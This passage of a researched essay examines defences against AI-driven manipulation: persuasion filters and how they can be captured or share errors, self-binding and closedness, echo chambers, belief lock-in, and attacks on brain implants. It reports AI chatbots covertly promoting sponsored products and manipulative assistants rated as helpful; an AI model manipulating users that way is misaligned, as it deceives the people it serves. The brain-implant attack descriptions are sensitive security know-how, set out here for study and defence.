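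Filters could stop a new view from spreading by blocking only a fraction of conversions. Suppose that each person who adopts a new moral view persuades 1.2 others on average. Starting from one convert, the 20th round adds about 38 new ones, since 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38. If filters prevent a fifth of the conversions, each convert persuades only 0.96 others, and the view slowly dies out. That is a good outcome if the view comes from a manipulator, but a disaster if the view is that slavery is wrong. A model of ordinary opinion would once have rated that view as highly unusual for a slave owner's son, so a filter based on the model could have blocked it.

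The argument is speculative and applies only to filters that treat surprise as evidence of an attack. The warden and the other firewalls that researchers have tested on people examine the conversation instead. Christiano also preferred to judge what a message would do to its reader. But a firewall that can't judge a moral argument on its merits may have little except surprise to go on, so surprise would be most tempting to use on moral questions, where using it does the most harm.

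A complete answer would be a filter that could tell good moral reasoning from bad, but nobody knows how to build one. Two partial answers look feasible. A firewall could treat surprise as a reason to examine a message more closely, but never as enough to block it or lower the sender's reputation. Developers could also test how often a filter mistakes people who changed their minds after long reading and discussion without AI for victims of manipulation. This test would cover only the kinds of change that have already happened, and someone would have to decide which of them were honest.

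People could also keep some discussions outside the filters' reach. Marchal and colleagues propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience, and regular in-person meetings might serve this purpose. Such meetings would matter most for debates about the filters themselves, because a bad filter could otherwise block the proposal to replace it.

### Ownership, legal duties and inspection

If users owned their firewalls, no company could earn money by turning the firewalls against them. *Guardian Angels* (2026) goes further and proposes AI models that each imitate one user's personality, values and preferences, so that the assistant's goals match the user's as far as possible. However, a thief who copied such a model would have an excellent tool for practicing how to manipulate that user. Individuals are also usually worse at security than large companies, although a break-in at a company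 could give an attacker millions of victims instead of one.

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, like the one a trustee owes a beneficiary. Under such a duty, a firewall's owner would break the law by taking a commission for favoring a product. The duty leaves the owner in charge, so it suits people who don't want to run their own software. But it deters only owners who expect to be caught, and the readers in Salvi's experiment seldom noticed the promotion. It also offers no protection from thieves, and the government that imposes it can make exceptions.

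Open code lets outsiders look for hidden instructions, but much of an AI model's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can interpret just by reading them. Users would also need proof that they are running the published version. With that proof, open code would help against secret government orders, because an official who had one dissident's firewall altered would have to give that person a different version from everyone else's. But attackers could also download the firewall and test messages on it until one got through.

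Outside auditors can find bias that individual users miss, because they can compare many conversations. In the case of the chatbot that hid its attempts to sell books, an auditor who knew which books were sponsored and looked at 100 readers' choices would find about 41 sponsored ones, compared with the 20 or so, give or take 4, expected by chance. That would be overwhelming evidence of bias, although hardly any single reader could have spotted it. The auditor needs to know who is paying, so Salvi and colleagues suggest inspecting the instructions that companies give their models as well as the models' behavior. They also suggest separating recommendations from commercial aims altogether.

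Auditors should measure which way a system pushes people instead of counting persuasive techniques. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) found at least one technique in all but three of 7,657 replies from five AI models in simulated everyday conversations. The techniques included logical appeals and encouragement, so an honest filter would fail an audit that only checked whether persuasive techniques were present.

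### Several filters instead of one

Competition allows people to leave a bad filter. Schneier's proposal in IEEE Security & Privacy would make this easier, because a personal data store that works with many AI models lets its owner switch without starting again. But people can leave only if they can tell that a filter is bad. In Sabour's experiment, 86 percent of people with a manipulative assistant found it helpful with emotional problems, almost the same as the 87 percent with a neutral one. Users in the eight-week study of covert persuasion did rate the biased chatbot slightly lower, so competition may do something to discourage bad filters. Public test results would discourage them more, and Forethought suggests tests that would let people compare AI systems on bias, sycophancy and manipulation.

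A user could also run several filters at once and follow the majority. If an attacker or a flaw has compromised each of three filters with a probability of 10 percent, independently of the others, the chance that at least two have failed is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 percent. If all three share one flaw, they fail together and the figure is 10 percent, so the extra filters achieve nothing. If a shared flaw accounts for half of each filter's risk, the majority fails about 5.8 percent of the time.

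Today's AI models make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on judging how two sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. Their errors were so similar that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never have all been wrong together. Using models from different developers helped little, because they shared nearly as many errors as models from the same developer.

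Tests that compare models two at a time can understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2 percent of math problems, more than twice what the similarities between pairs of models implied. That was only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Neither study involved manipulation, where shared errors could be more or less common. But an attacker would deliberately look for shared errors, so these figures are more likely to understate the risk than overstate it.

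Using several different filters also has drawbacks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so a user who wants independent filters may have to accept weaker ones. Suppose the best filter fails 10 percent of the time and three weaker, independent filters each fail 20 percent of the time. A majority vote of the three would fail 10.4 percent of the time, slightly more often than the best filter alone. Each extra filter that reads a user's private messages also gives attackers another place to steal them from. If each of three filters independently has a 10 percent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 27 percent.

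The voting rule can reduce some of these drawbacks. If any one filter can issue a warning, the user gets no warning of an attack only when all three miss it, which happens 0.1 percent of the time if they are independent. If blocking a message takes a majority, one captured filter can't censor alone. It can still raise false alarms, which would annoy the user and might teach her to ignore real ones.

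People may also choose filters that flatter them. Someone who dislikes criticism could pick three filters that all label it manipulative, and feel reassured that the filters agree. Regulators could set a minimum standard for filters, but that would give them some control over every one. The standard would be harder to abuse if it covered only faults that people of any political view could check, such as undisclosed payments or the suppression of complaints about the filter.

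## Shutting out persuasion and binding one's future self

Someone who trusts neither persuaders nor the owners of filters can shut out persuasion through closedness, a policy of refusing certain messages or refusing to change one's mind because of them. Closedness requires no AI and can work even against a persuader far more capable than the target, but it keeps out good arguments along with bad ones.

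Suppose a woman plans to leave her savings to a hospital, and an AI system tries to persuade her to leave them to a political movement instead. She could refuse to listen and block its messages. She could listen to its arguments but give them no weight. She could delay, changing her will only if she still wants to after six months. Or she could make change impossible by putting the money in a trust that she can't alter or, if technology ever allows it, by editing her own mind so that she can never come to support the movement.

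Listening without updating may be the hardest of these to do. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved toward the assistant's view. Making change impossible gives the most protection, but it preserves any mistake she has already made.

### Ulysses and his crew

Delay and permanent commitment are both forms of self-binding, which means restricting one's own future choices or changes of mind. The classic example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens although their song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax so they can't hear it, and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Ulysses hears the song and longs to go to the Sirens, but the ropes hold him until the ship has passed and the crew untie him.

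In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses to explain how people who expect to be irrational at times can plan around it. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed practical examples, including a clinic in Denver where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their addiction and leave it with the staff, who would mail it if a drug test found cocaine. A doctor might address his letter to the board that licensed him. He could still take the drug, but he would probably lose his career.

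Schelling also showed that commitments can help people against opponents, because there is no point in threatening someone who can't give in. Similarly, an attacker has no reason to try to persuade the woman if she can't alter her trust. But this deters only attackers who know about the commitment and believe it.

Shutting out persuasion can also shut out useful warnings, just as sailors who plug their ears against the Sirens can't hear a shout about rocks. Whoever enforces a commitment has to judge whether a later change of mind comes from manipulation or from something the person has learned. Self-binding also favors a person's earlier judgment over her later one, which is a mistake if she has already been manipulated, as a new convert to a cult may gladly sign away her freedom to leave.

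### When ignoring evidence is rational

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, illustrates this with a race between two horses, A and B, that seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse pays $1 if it wins and loses $2 if it doesn't. Betting would lose 50 cents on average, so it is better not to bet. But horse A has a 75 percent chance of winning in rain, and B has a 75 percent chance in sunshine. Someone who first hears an accurate weather forecast can back the right horse and expect to make

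0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2 = $0.25.

In general, if *E* stands for each thing she might learn and *f* for each option she has,

Σ Pr(*E*) × max EU(*f* given *E*) ≥ max EU(*f*).

The left side is what she can expect if she learns first and then picks the best option, and the right side is what she can expect if she picks now. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare learning first to choosing the best tax system for each state separately. A government with that freedom can't do worse than one that must choose a single system for the whole country, because it could choose the same system everywhere. Likewise, someone who learns first can still pick what she would have picked anyway.

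The theorem also covers information from liars. If a stranger at the racetrack offers a tip, an ideal reasoner can listen, allow for the chance that he is lying, and ignore him if the tip is worthless. A sender's hostility therefore justifies refusing a message only if one of the theorem's assumptions also fails. An adversary can undermine several of them.

Good's reasoner correctly allows for how her evidence reached her. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* describes a coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time, though nobody knows which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the listener treats these as a fair sample, she will think the coin is 89 percent likely to favor heads. But if the speaker reports every head and hides every tail, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance that the coin favors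 heads is only about 6 percent.

Suppose she can bet on which side the coin favors, at the same stakes as in the horse race. If she knows the speaker's rule, she can expect to gain about 63 cents by listening to his report first. If she would mistake the report for a fair sample, she can expect to lose about 40 cents and would do better not to listen, even though the report is entirely true. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), which models how a propagandist affects public belief about science, similarly argues that outright fraud is riskier than other forms of manipulation and often less effective. It adds that journalists who try to be fair to both sides can unintentionally have the same effect as a propagandist.

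Good also assumes that she is certain to respond correctly to what she learns. In Neth's example, Ann can see one flip of a coin of unknown bias before betting on the next. A sensible bet after the first flip would be worth 33 cents on average. But Ann suspects that she might read too much into one flip and make a reckless bet that would lose $2 on average. If she thinks the chance of this is more than one in seven, she should refuse to look. An adversary can search for the message most likely to make her overreact, which could raise the chance well above one in seven. Neth concludes that refusing even accurate information can be rational if someone has designed it to manipulate.

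A further assumption is that the decision to look doesn't affect anything else that matters. This can fail when someone has predicted what a person will do. In an example from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would choose without any evidence, and puts $1 in it. Someone then offers you a note that names the box with the money and is 90 percent reliable. You get the dollar if you ignore the note and the psychologist is right about you, but only 90 cents on average if you read the note and follow it. A blackmailer could exploit predictions by sending threats only to people they expect to read them, so someone known for never reading threats would receive fewer.

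Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's limit on persuasion, the theorem assumes a person's values are fixed, so it does not apply to messages that would change what she wants.

Courts and investors already exclude evidence for reasons like these. *Evidence under Adversarial Conditions* argues that if a jury sees a fact only because someone expected it to mislead them, considering it will probably make their beliefs less accurate. Courts and investors therefore prefer evidence that is hard to manipulate or comes from a source with little reason to manipulate it. The essay's example is Enron, an energy company that the press praised as highly innovative before it collapsed. The praise may have been accurate, but it drew investors' attention away from the company's risks. The essay's author was tempted to invest, but found Enron's financial statements and share price a better guide and decided to wait.

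### The dogmatism paradox

A more tempting reason to refuse a message is that one already knows the answer. The philosopher Saul Kripke based a paradox on this idea in a 1972 lecture. Suppose a woman knows that her car is in the parking lot. Then she also knows that any evidence to the contrary is misleading, and people should disregard evidence they know to be misleading. So when a reliable colleague says he saw a car just like hers being towed, she should apparently ignore him. By the same reasoning, anyone who knows anything could ignore all future evidence against it.

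Gilbert Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge, and most philosophers accepted this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. The woman knew where her car was before she heard the report, but afterwards she no longer knows, so she can't dismiss the report as misleading. Kripke noted that this doesn't stop a dogmatist who acts early, for instance by avoiding her colleague all day. In *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, Sharon and Spectre also object that Harman still allows her to know, before she hears any report, that all contrary evidence would be misleading. They find this implausible whatever happens later.

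Bob Beddor argues, partly from Good's theorem, that it is irrational even to plan to avoid contrary evidence. His argument is good when the evidence comes from an honest colleague, but much weaker against an adversary, because the theorem's assumptions may then fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an auditor who expects a biased list of facts and ignores it when it arrives. He does so because of what he has learned about the list, not because he is confident in his own conclusion, so he is not being dogmatic. A defender can adopt the same rule and refuse messages because of evidence about how they were produced, but never merely because they contradict her beliefs.

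### When good arguments prove nothing

Often a person knows little about the source and can judge only the argument. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different history of the ancient world, as a young man and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. Alexander finally read other fringe historians, whose theories were just as convincing but contradicted one another, and concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field. He decided to believe the professors and ignore any further arguments.

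This fits Bayes's rule. If 90 percent of true theories and 30 percent of false ones have convincing arguments, hearing a convincing argument triples the odds that a theory is true. If the figure is 90 percent for both, hearing one leaves the odds unchanged. A superhuman persuader could make equally good cases for true and false claims on almost any subject, and people would be as helpless on those subjects as Alexander was with ancient history.

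Alexander recommends this policy for most people most of the time, but he applies it himself only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks that people who take every good argument seriously are more likely to become terrorists or cranks, but that only they can discover that something everyone believes is wrong. The policy also leaves people with whatever they believed before. He points out that in some communities, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. If a manipulator has already shaped someone's beliefs, refusing to update will keep those beliefs in place.

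### How closedness can serve a manipulator

A manipulator can also teach people to shut out other views. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes two ways a group can lose touch with outside views. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear other voices, perhaps only because they get their news from like-minded friends. In an echo chamber, members hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Showing people what they have missed can burst a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber.

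It can do so because the group's leaders have predicted the criticism. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group and will make them deny it. When outsiders deny it, the leader's prediction comes true and his followers trust him more. Something similar happened with Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child trafficking ring at a pizza restaurant in Washington. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Members of the online forum where he had learned of the theory decided that he was a paid actor, and took this as further evidence of the conspiracy.

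The followers mistakenly treat denials of the ghosts as evidence for them. Outsiders would deny the ghosts whether or not they existed, so a denial shouldn't change a follower's confidence. People can test their own beliefs in the same way, by asking what they would expect critics to say if the belief were false. If critics are already saying exactly that, their criticism can't count in the belief's favor.

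Philosophers disagree about whether echo chambers are always bad. In *There is no fresh air*, Carey and Ventham argue that existing definitions, including Nguyen's, apply to almost every social group, and that people with limited time and knowledge need such groups to get anything done. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues instead that bubbles and echo chambers are inherently harmful and that people should try to escape them. Nguyen accepts that an anti-Nazi in Germany during the party's rise would have done well to distrust most people.

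Distrust can protect someone or trap them, and the pattern of distrust alone doesn't show which. It is more useful to ask who recommended it and whether they exempted themselves. A woman who ignores all political messages for a month shuts out every persuader equally. A follower who ignores everyone except the leader becomes much easier for that leader to persuade, as does a user for her firewall once it has taught her to distrust every other source.

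### Decoupling deliberation from competition

Whole groups can close themselves off too. Christiano has proposed "decoupling" deliberation from competition. Deliberation here means working out what one wants, learning about the world and settling disagreements, while competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He worries that as AI speeds up competition, people will adopt whichever beliefs spread fastest or help them win, instead of those they would reach by careful thought.

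Christiano would let AI systems compete on people's behalf while the people think. Pausing competition would also give them time, but everyone would have to agree to stop, including those who were winning. Suppose Alice and Bob each have an AI that earns money for them and protects them from attack, including hostile messages. They can then take years to decide what they want, alone or with others, before telling their AIs how to use the resources the AIs have gathered. If this worked, their conclusions would not depend on what had happened in the competition.

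The plan requires AIs that reliably serve their users and are capable enough to protect them. Even then, Christiano doubts that the separation could be complete, because talking to other people is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice needs Bob's experience and arguments to think well, and most people want company. But every conversation gives Bob an opportunity to manipulate her. If they fear manipulation, each has a reason to become smarter faster than the other, although both might prefer to go slowly.

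Alice and Bob could deliberate separately and meet again later. But either might have turned hostile in the meantime, and it could be hard to prove that they hadn't. One reader of the proposal worried that small groups whose members trusted one another would still think well but be unable to share what they learned, because outsiders would suspect manipulation. Christiano suggested that Alice and Bob could share detailed records of their time apart, or agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation. Wei Dai replied that almost nobody was studying how to define or enforce such an agreement.

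Isolation also removes a check on bad thinking. A community that reasons badly normally loses wealth and influence to communities that reason better, but under decoupling its AI would protect its resources however foolish its conclusions became. Christiano finds this scary but still favors decoupling on balance. He suggests keeping some harmless competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live.

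Wei Dai is more pessimistic. He thinks the intellectual standards of the European Enlightenment spread largely because societies that held them conquered others or became richer. Without such pressure, standards might drift at random, like fashions in clothes. He expected the future to lose more than half of its potential value through failures of deliberation. Christiano guessed that it would lose about 10 percent through failures that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 percent through failures that are harder to avoid. Neither has much evidence. Christiano sees little historical support for permanent decline, and Wei Dai replies that nobody could expect direct evidence of something so far in the future.

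The proposal also takes time that people may not have. Christiano imagined human deliberation lasting ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but later said this might be unrealistic.

### Reversible and permanent closedness

The most important question for a person or group that shuts out persuasion may be whether they can later undo the decision. The table compares three reversible designs with a permanent one.

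| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | A change takes effect only if the person still wants it after a fixed time | The persuader can keep up the pressure until the time is over |
| Trusted panel | People whom she chose in advance hear the arguments and must approve the change | The persuader can work on the panel instead |
| Scheduled reopening | She ignores a subject until a set date, then hears from critics | Attackers can prepare for the date |
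| Permanent closure | Nothing can change the belief or plan | Any existing mistake lasts forever |

Some evidence supports waiting periods. In the British policy experiments, most of the AI's effect had worn off five to ten months later. A wait of that length would protect people less against a persuader who stayed in touch. A panel is safer if its members disagree with one another and don't all rely on the same filter. With scheduled reopening, outside critics should choose what the person hears, since an echo chamber whose members chose their own critics would pass every review.

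Reversible designs are not always safer. Suppose that each review has a probability *a* of correcting a mistaken belief, and a probability *b* that manipulators use it to overturn a correct one. If these probabilities stay the same, then after many reviews the chance that the belief is mistaken settles at

*b* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 50 percent and *b* is 2 percent, the long-run chance that the belief is mistaken is about 4 percent. If that chance was 20 percent to begin with, permanent closure would leave it there. But if manipulators succeeded as often as honest critics did, the chance would rise to 50 percent, and permanent closure would be better. In this example, reviews improve matters in the long run only if they are more than four times as likely to correct a mistake as to create one. But reversibility also lets someone who notices that her reviews are going badly postpone the next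 one, an advantage the formula leaves out.

### Making a belief permanent

People can already commit their money permanently, but they can't yet do the same with their beliefs and preferences. The philosopher William MacAskill warns in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that they may one day be able to, by choosing exactly which beliefs and preferences they have. This would be easiest for digital people, who could edit their own code, but a good enough understanding of neuroscience might make it possible for biological people too. A religious zealot could choose to be unshakeably certain of his faith. A political extremist might make himself as certain of his ideology to prove his loyalty, and ordinary people might face social pressure to make themselves incapable of accepting views that their community abhors.

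Unshakeable certainty differs in kind from stubbornness because no evidence can reduce it. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure of a belief should fall to about 50 percent after seeing three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if she is wrong as if she is right, but the same evidence would not move someone who is 100 percent sure. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds that a belief is wrong, and for her those odds start at zero and stay there.

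A preference can also become permanent if the person who has it wants to keep it. MacAskill gives the example of someone who wants to obey a religious teacher and wants to keep wanting this. She may be able to reverse the change, but she will never choose to. Temporary power can last in a similar way. A government secure in power for ten years could use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A group that closed itself off for ten years could likewise use that time to make sure its members would vote for 20 more. To prevent this, someone outside the group would need the power to reopen it.

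MacAskill is most worried about people who permanently fix their beliefs and then hold power for an extremely long time. Until now, death has limited how long any one person could hold power, but advanced technology might remove that limit. Fear of manipulation could make the problem worse by giving even moderate people a reason to fix their beliefs. Manipulators would then have a reason to reach people just before they did so, because no later rebuttal could change their minds back.

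After alignment, one of Christiano's largest concerns about AI is that bad views will be locked in prematurely. He is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible, even for people who want to make them, and he accepts that this is paternalistic. Such restrictions would deprive people of the protection that permanent commitments give against threats and persuasion. Enforcing a ban on self-modification might also require inspecting people's minds, a power that manipulators would want.

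A narrower rule could forbid permanent changes to beliefs and values but still allow binding commitments about actions. The woman with the savings could lock up her money so that no persuader could get her to move it, and still be free to decide that she had chosen the wrong cause. Ulysses was similarly bound in body but not in mind, although his restraint was temporary and hers would be permanent.

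## Attacks through brain implants and neural devices

Refusing to listen does not protect a person against an attacker who can reach the brain without going through the eyes or ears. Brain-computer interfaces, which record brain activity, stimulate the brain or do both, could give an attacker that access. Tu (2026) reports in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that implants are starting to move from short laboratory sessions to long-term use at home.

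Reading from a brain means measuring its activity and inferring something from it, usually with machine learning. Implants can already turn the brain activity of paralyzed people into text, speech and cursor movements. Headsets with electrodes on the scalp pick up a much blurrier signal that combines the activity of huge numbers of neurons. Writing to a brain means changing its activity, usually with an electric current. In deep brain stimulation, a pulse generator, typically in the chest, drives electrodes deep in the brain. More than 100,000 people had received the treatment by 2016, mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, according to *Brainjacking* by Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues.

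Writing to the brain is still crude. A current affects the neurons around the electrode whatever they are doing, and neuroscientists don't know how the brain represents most things, as *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) points out. A stimulator can make someone tremble or feel elated, but no existing device can create a particular belief, such as that a certain politician is honest.

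### Stealing information

Ienca and Haselager (2016), in *Hacking the brain*, use "brain-hacking" to mean illicitly accessing or manipulating neural information. *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Martinovic, Davies and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known demonstration of illicit access. The researchers put an Emotiv gaming headset on 28 computer science students and flashed images on a screen. The electrical signal from people's scalps tends to peak about 300 milliseconds after they see something that matters to them, so the researchers looked for the image that produced the strongest response.

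The software correctly guessed the birth month of almost 60 percent of students on its first try, compared with 8 percent by chance. It guessed the first digit of a PIN correctly for about 20 percent, compared with 10 percent by chance. If it did equally well on all four digits, it would guess the whole PIN about once in 625 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 by chance, which would still be of little use to a thief. *Side-channel attacks against the human brain* (Lange, Massart and colleagues, 2018) later confirmed that a PIN can be partly recovered.

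The conditions favored the attacker. The students sat still, followed instructions, and had memorized the PIN just for the test. An early attempt to identify their banks from logos failed because they recognized all the logos. But the headset gave every app the raw signal, so a malicious game could have run a similar test without tampering with anything.

Bagley and colleagues warn that an attacker could store stolen brain recordings until better software can extract more from them. Removing names from the recordings may not make them anonymous, because brain signals differ enough between people to identify their owner. Nobody can replace these identifying patterns as they would a stolen password.

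### Disrupting a device

An attacker doesn't need to understand the wearer's thoughts to interfere with a neural device. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces*, summarizes tests by a team that included the security researcher Zahra Tarkhani. The team attacked a game in which players use brain signals to control a cursor, a wheelchair and a robotic arm. The game came from Cybathlon 2024, a competition for users of assistive technology. The team took over all three tasks in about eight seconds by replaying recorded signals or inventing plausible ones. Their paper, *NERVE Attacks* (2026), reports 17 new attacks and finds that generative AI makes such attacks easier for people without expertise.

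Other researchers have overridden a headset's readings by radio from about three meters away, even through a wall, according to Bagley and colleagues. They took control of a virtual keyboard, a drone and a meditation app. All of these attacks falsified the device's readings without affecting the brain. False readings can still be dangerous if the device steers a wheelchair, and they can make a speech implant say things its user didn't intend.

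Disrupting a stimulator affects the patient more directly. Pycroft and colleagues note that switching one off can bring symptoms back suddenly and severely, and that disabling it permanently would mean more surgery. Bagley and colleagues expect criminals to block patients' treatment and demand a ransom to restore it.

### Changing movement, mood or choice

Pycroft and colleagues call unauthorized control of a brain implant "brainjacking". Their most worrying examples are side effects that doctors have already caused by accident. Poorly chosen settings have worsened movement problems and pain, and case reports link stimulation through particular electrode contacts to mania, hypersexuality and compulsive gambling. Stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, has caused fear and panic in some patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. An attacker who changed the settings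 might be able to reproduce some of these effects, though they vary with the patient's anatomy and electrode position.

The most ambitious proposed attack is to reward a patient's brain whenever the patient does what the attacker wants, the same kind of conditioning used to train laboratory animals. It comes closer to controlling someone's choices than the other proposed attacks. The attacker would need uninterrupted control of the implant for a long time and a way to watch the patient. Pycroft and colleagues describe several of their proposed attacks as highly speculative, and nobody appears to have carried out this one.

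Bagley and colleagues argue that emotion and alertness affect how people judge risk, so an attacker could make someone more trusting or careless without controlling any particular thought. Even a slight increase in trust would make the person easier to persuade in conversation. Combining stimulation with conversation could therefore partly make up for stimulators' inability to write beliefs, but no one has tested how well this would work.

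### Why a wearer may not notice

People can't reliably tell where their motives come from. In 2009, Michel Desmurget and his colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients who were awake during surgery. Stimulating one region made patients want to move, and at higher intensity they believed they had moved when they hadn't. Stimulating another region made them move, but they denied having done so. People who can be mistaken about their own movements could presumably also misjudge why they have started to enjoy gambling.

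A Dutch man receiving brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder became devoted to the music of Johnny Cash, which had never been a particular favorite. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to the music he had liked before. The change was harmless, and this is only one case, but it is hard to see how he could have recognized the new taste as an effect of the device while it was running, since, like the jazz lover in Ammann's example, he simply found that he liked something.

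In a more serious Dutch case, published in 2004, stimulation relieved a 62-year-old man's Parkinson's disease but made him manic. He ran up large debts, and doctors judged him unable to make his own decisions. Adjusting the stimulator restored his judgment but left him severely disabled. The doctors asked him to choose while he was not manic, and he chose to have the stimulation and live in a psychiatric hospital. Defenders can consult a mind that a device has altered in a similar way, by reducing or stopping the stimulation and asking again. That would not undo what the person had learned or the habits they had formed in the meantime.

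Relatives may notice a change first. In interviews published in 2015, caregivers of Parkinson's patients reported personality changes after stimulation more often than the patients did. However, the disease, its drugs, and relief from years of illness can also change personality. The ethicist Frederic Gilbert and his colleagues argued in 2018 that claims about stimulation changing personality rested on thin evidence, including a few much-discussed cases. The cases show that such changes can happen, but they don't show how often they happen or that an attacker could produce a particular change.

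Doctors would also have trouble recognizing an attack. Pycroft and colleagues say that implants fail fairly often and that diagnostic tests afterwards are rare, so sabotage could be mistaken for an ordinary fault. Bagley and colleagues know of no well-validated method for detecting abnormal changes in cognition.

### The security record in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no public case of anyone maliciously taking over a patient's brain implant. The nearest demonstrations involve other medical devices. Pycroft and colleagues describe a researcher who took control of an insulin pump from 90 meters away, and report that US Vice President Dick Cheney had the wireless function of his implanted defibrillator disabled for fear of assassination.

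The most serious recent flaw was in the FL-100, a stimulator worn on the head that passes a weak current through the scalp to treat depression. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-18164 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, every unit accepted the same undocumented built-in credential. Anyone within Bluetooth range with this credential could change the stimulation. An attacker could also override the safety limits, according to a copy of the official advisory in Blue Goat Cyber's *Flow Neuroscience FL-100*. The advisory told users to install the latest firmware (the device's built-in software) and said that no one had reported an attack. Less than four weeks later, the FL-100 went on sale in the United States as the first device of its kind that regulators had approved for home use, according to Pennic's *Flow Neuroscience Launches FDA-Approved At-Home tDCS Treatment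 for Major Depressive Disorder* (2026).

Flaws in other products have mostly exposed data. *CVE-2026-2671* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a brain-training headset that sent sensitive information unencrypted, though it rates the flaw as low severity. In April 2026, attackers reached the corporate network of Medtronic, a major maker of brain stimulators. The company said the attack did not affect its products or patient safety because they relied on separate networks, according to Claims Journal's *Medtronic Says Cyberattack on IT Network Has Not Disrupted Operations* (2026).

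This record suggests that hijacking implants is not yet a common crime. It can't show that implants are secure, because few people have them, criminals have easier ways to make money, and hospitals seldom investigate failures.

### Protecting the device

Unlike the brain, a stimulator has a specification. A doctor chose its settings, and engineers can make it hard for anyone to change them unnoticed. In *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025) recommend that implants verify the sender's identity before accepting a command, with separate logins for viewing data and changing settings. They also recommend that devices check that updates are genuine and return to an earlier version if an update fails, since an implant may have to run for 12 to 15 years.

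The FL-100 shows why each device needs its own key, because if all units share one secret, a single leak exposes them all. But strict authentication can also lock out a doctor in an emergency. Verdict, a technology news site, gives the need for emergency access as a reason for the weak passwords that researchers found on implanted stimulators. Authentication also can't stop a clinic or manufacturer from misusing its own access.

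Hardware limits would protect a patient even from someone with the right password. Most implants block dangerous settings in firmware, but Pycroft and colleagues think an attacker might bypass those blocks. A circuit that can't deliver more than a certain charge would be much harder to defeat from a distance. Yet the reports of mania and gambling come from ordinary treatment, so a limit that prevents burns or tissue damage may still allow changes in personality. To protect a patient's motives, a device would also need to restrict which electrodes can be active, and perhaps allow that selection to be changed only in a clinic.

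Processing brain signals on the device protects the information in them. If the students' headset had sent apps only the wearer's intention to move left, instead of the raw signal, the attack on their PINs would have failed. Encryption can protect whatever leaves the device. A 2020 survey that Schroder and colleagues cite found no encryption in seven leading designs, largely because it uses scarce battery power, but the same work produced a design that could encrypt data within its power limits.

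Logs are the best remedy for an attack that the patient can't feel. If an implant recorded every change of settings in a form that nobody could alter, a doctor could check whether a patient's new recklessness began on the day someone changed which electrodes were active. Sending a copy to a relative or an independent clinic would help, since a patient who likes the change has no reason to check the log. If a patient's personality changed while the settings stayed the same, the log would not explain why, but it would make tampering a less likely cause.

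A manual shutoff should work without the device's software, so that an attacker can't disable it. It is most useful to someone who feels pain or sees an arm move on its own, and less useful to someone who feels wonderful. Stopping treatment is also dangerous for some patients, and Tu lists the loss of functions that people have come to depend on as a risk of implants. A safer design might return to the last settings that the patient and doctor approved together. A patient could also authorize someone else in advance to use the switch, though an attacker could then target that person.

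### Neurorights

Law can punish tampering and require manufacturers to take precautions. In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Its Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023, in a case that former senator Guido Girardi brought against Emotiv, which made the headset Martinovic and colleagues used. Girardi had bought another Emotiv headset and objected to the company keeping his brain data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the authorities to examine the product. It held that people who consent to use a product do not thereby consent to research, even on anonymized data.

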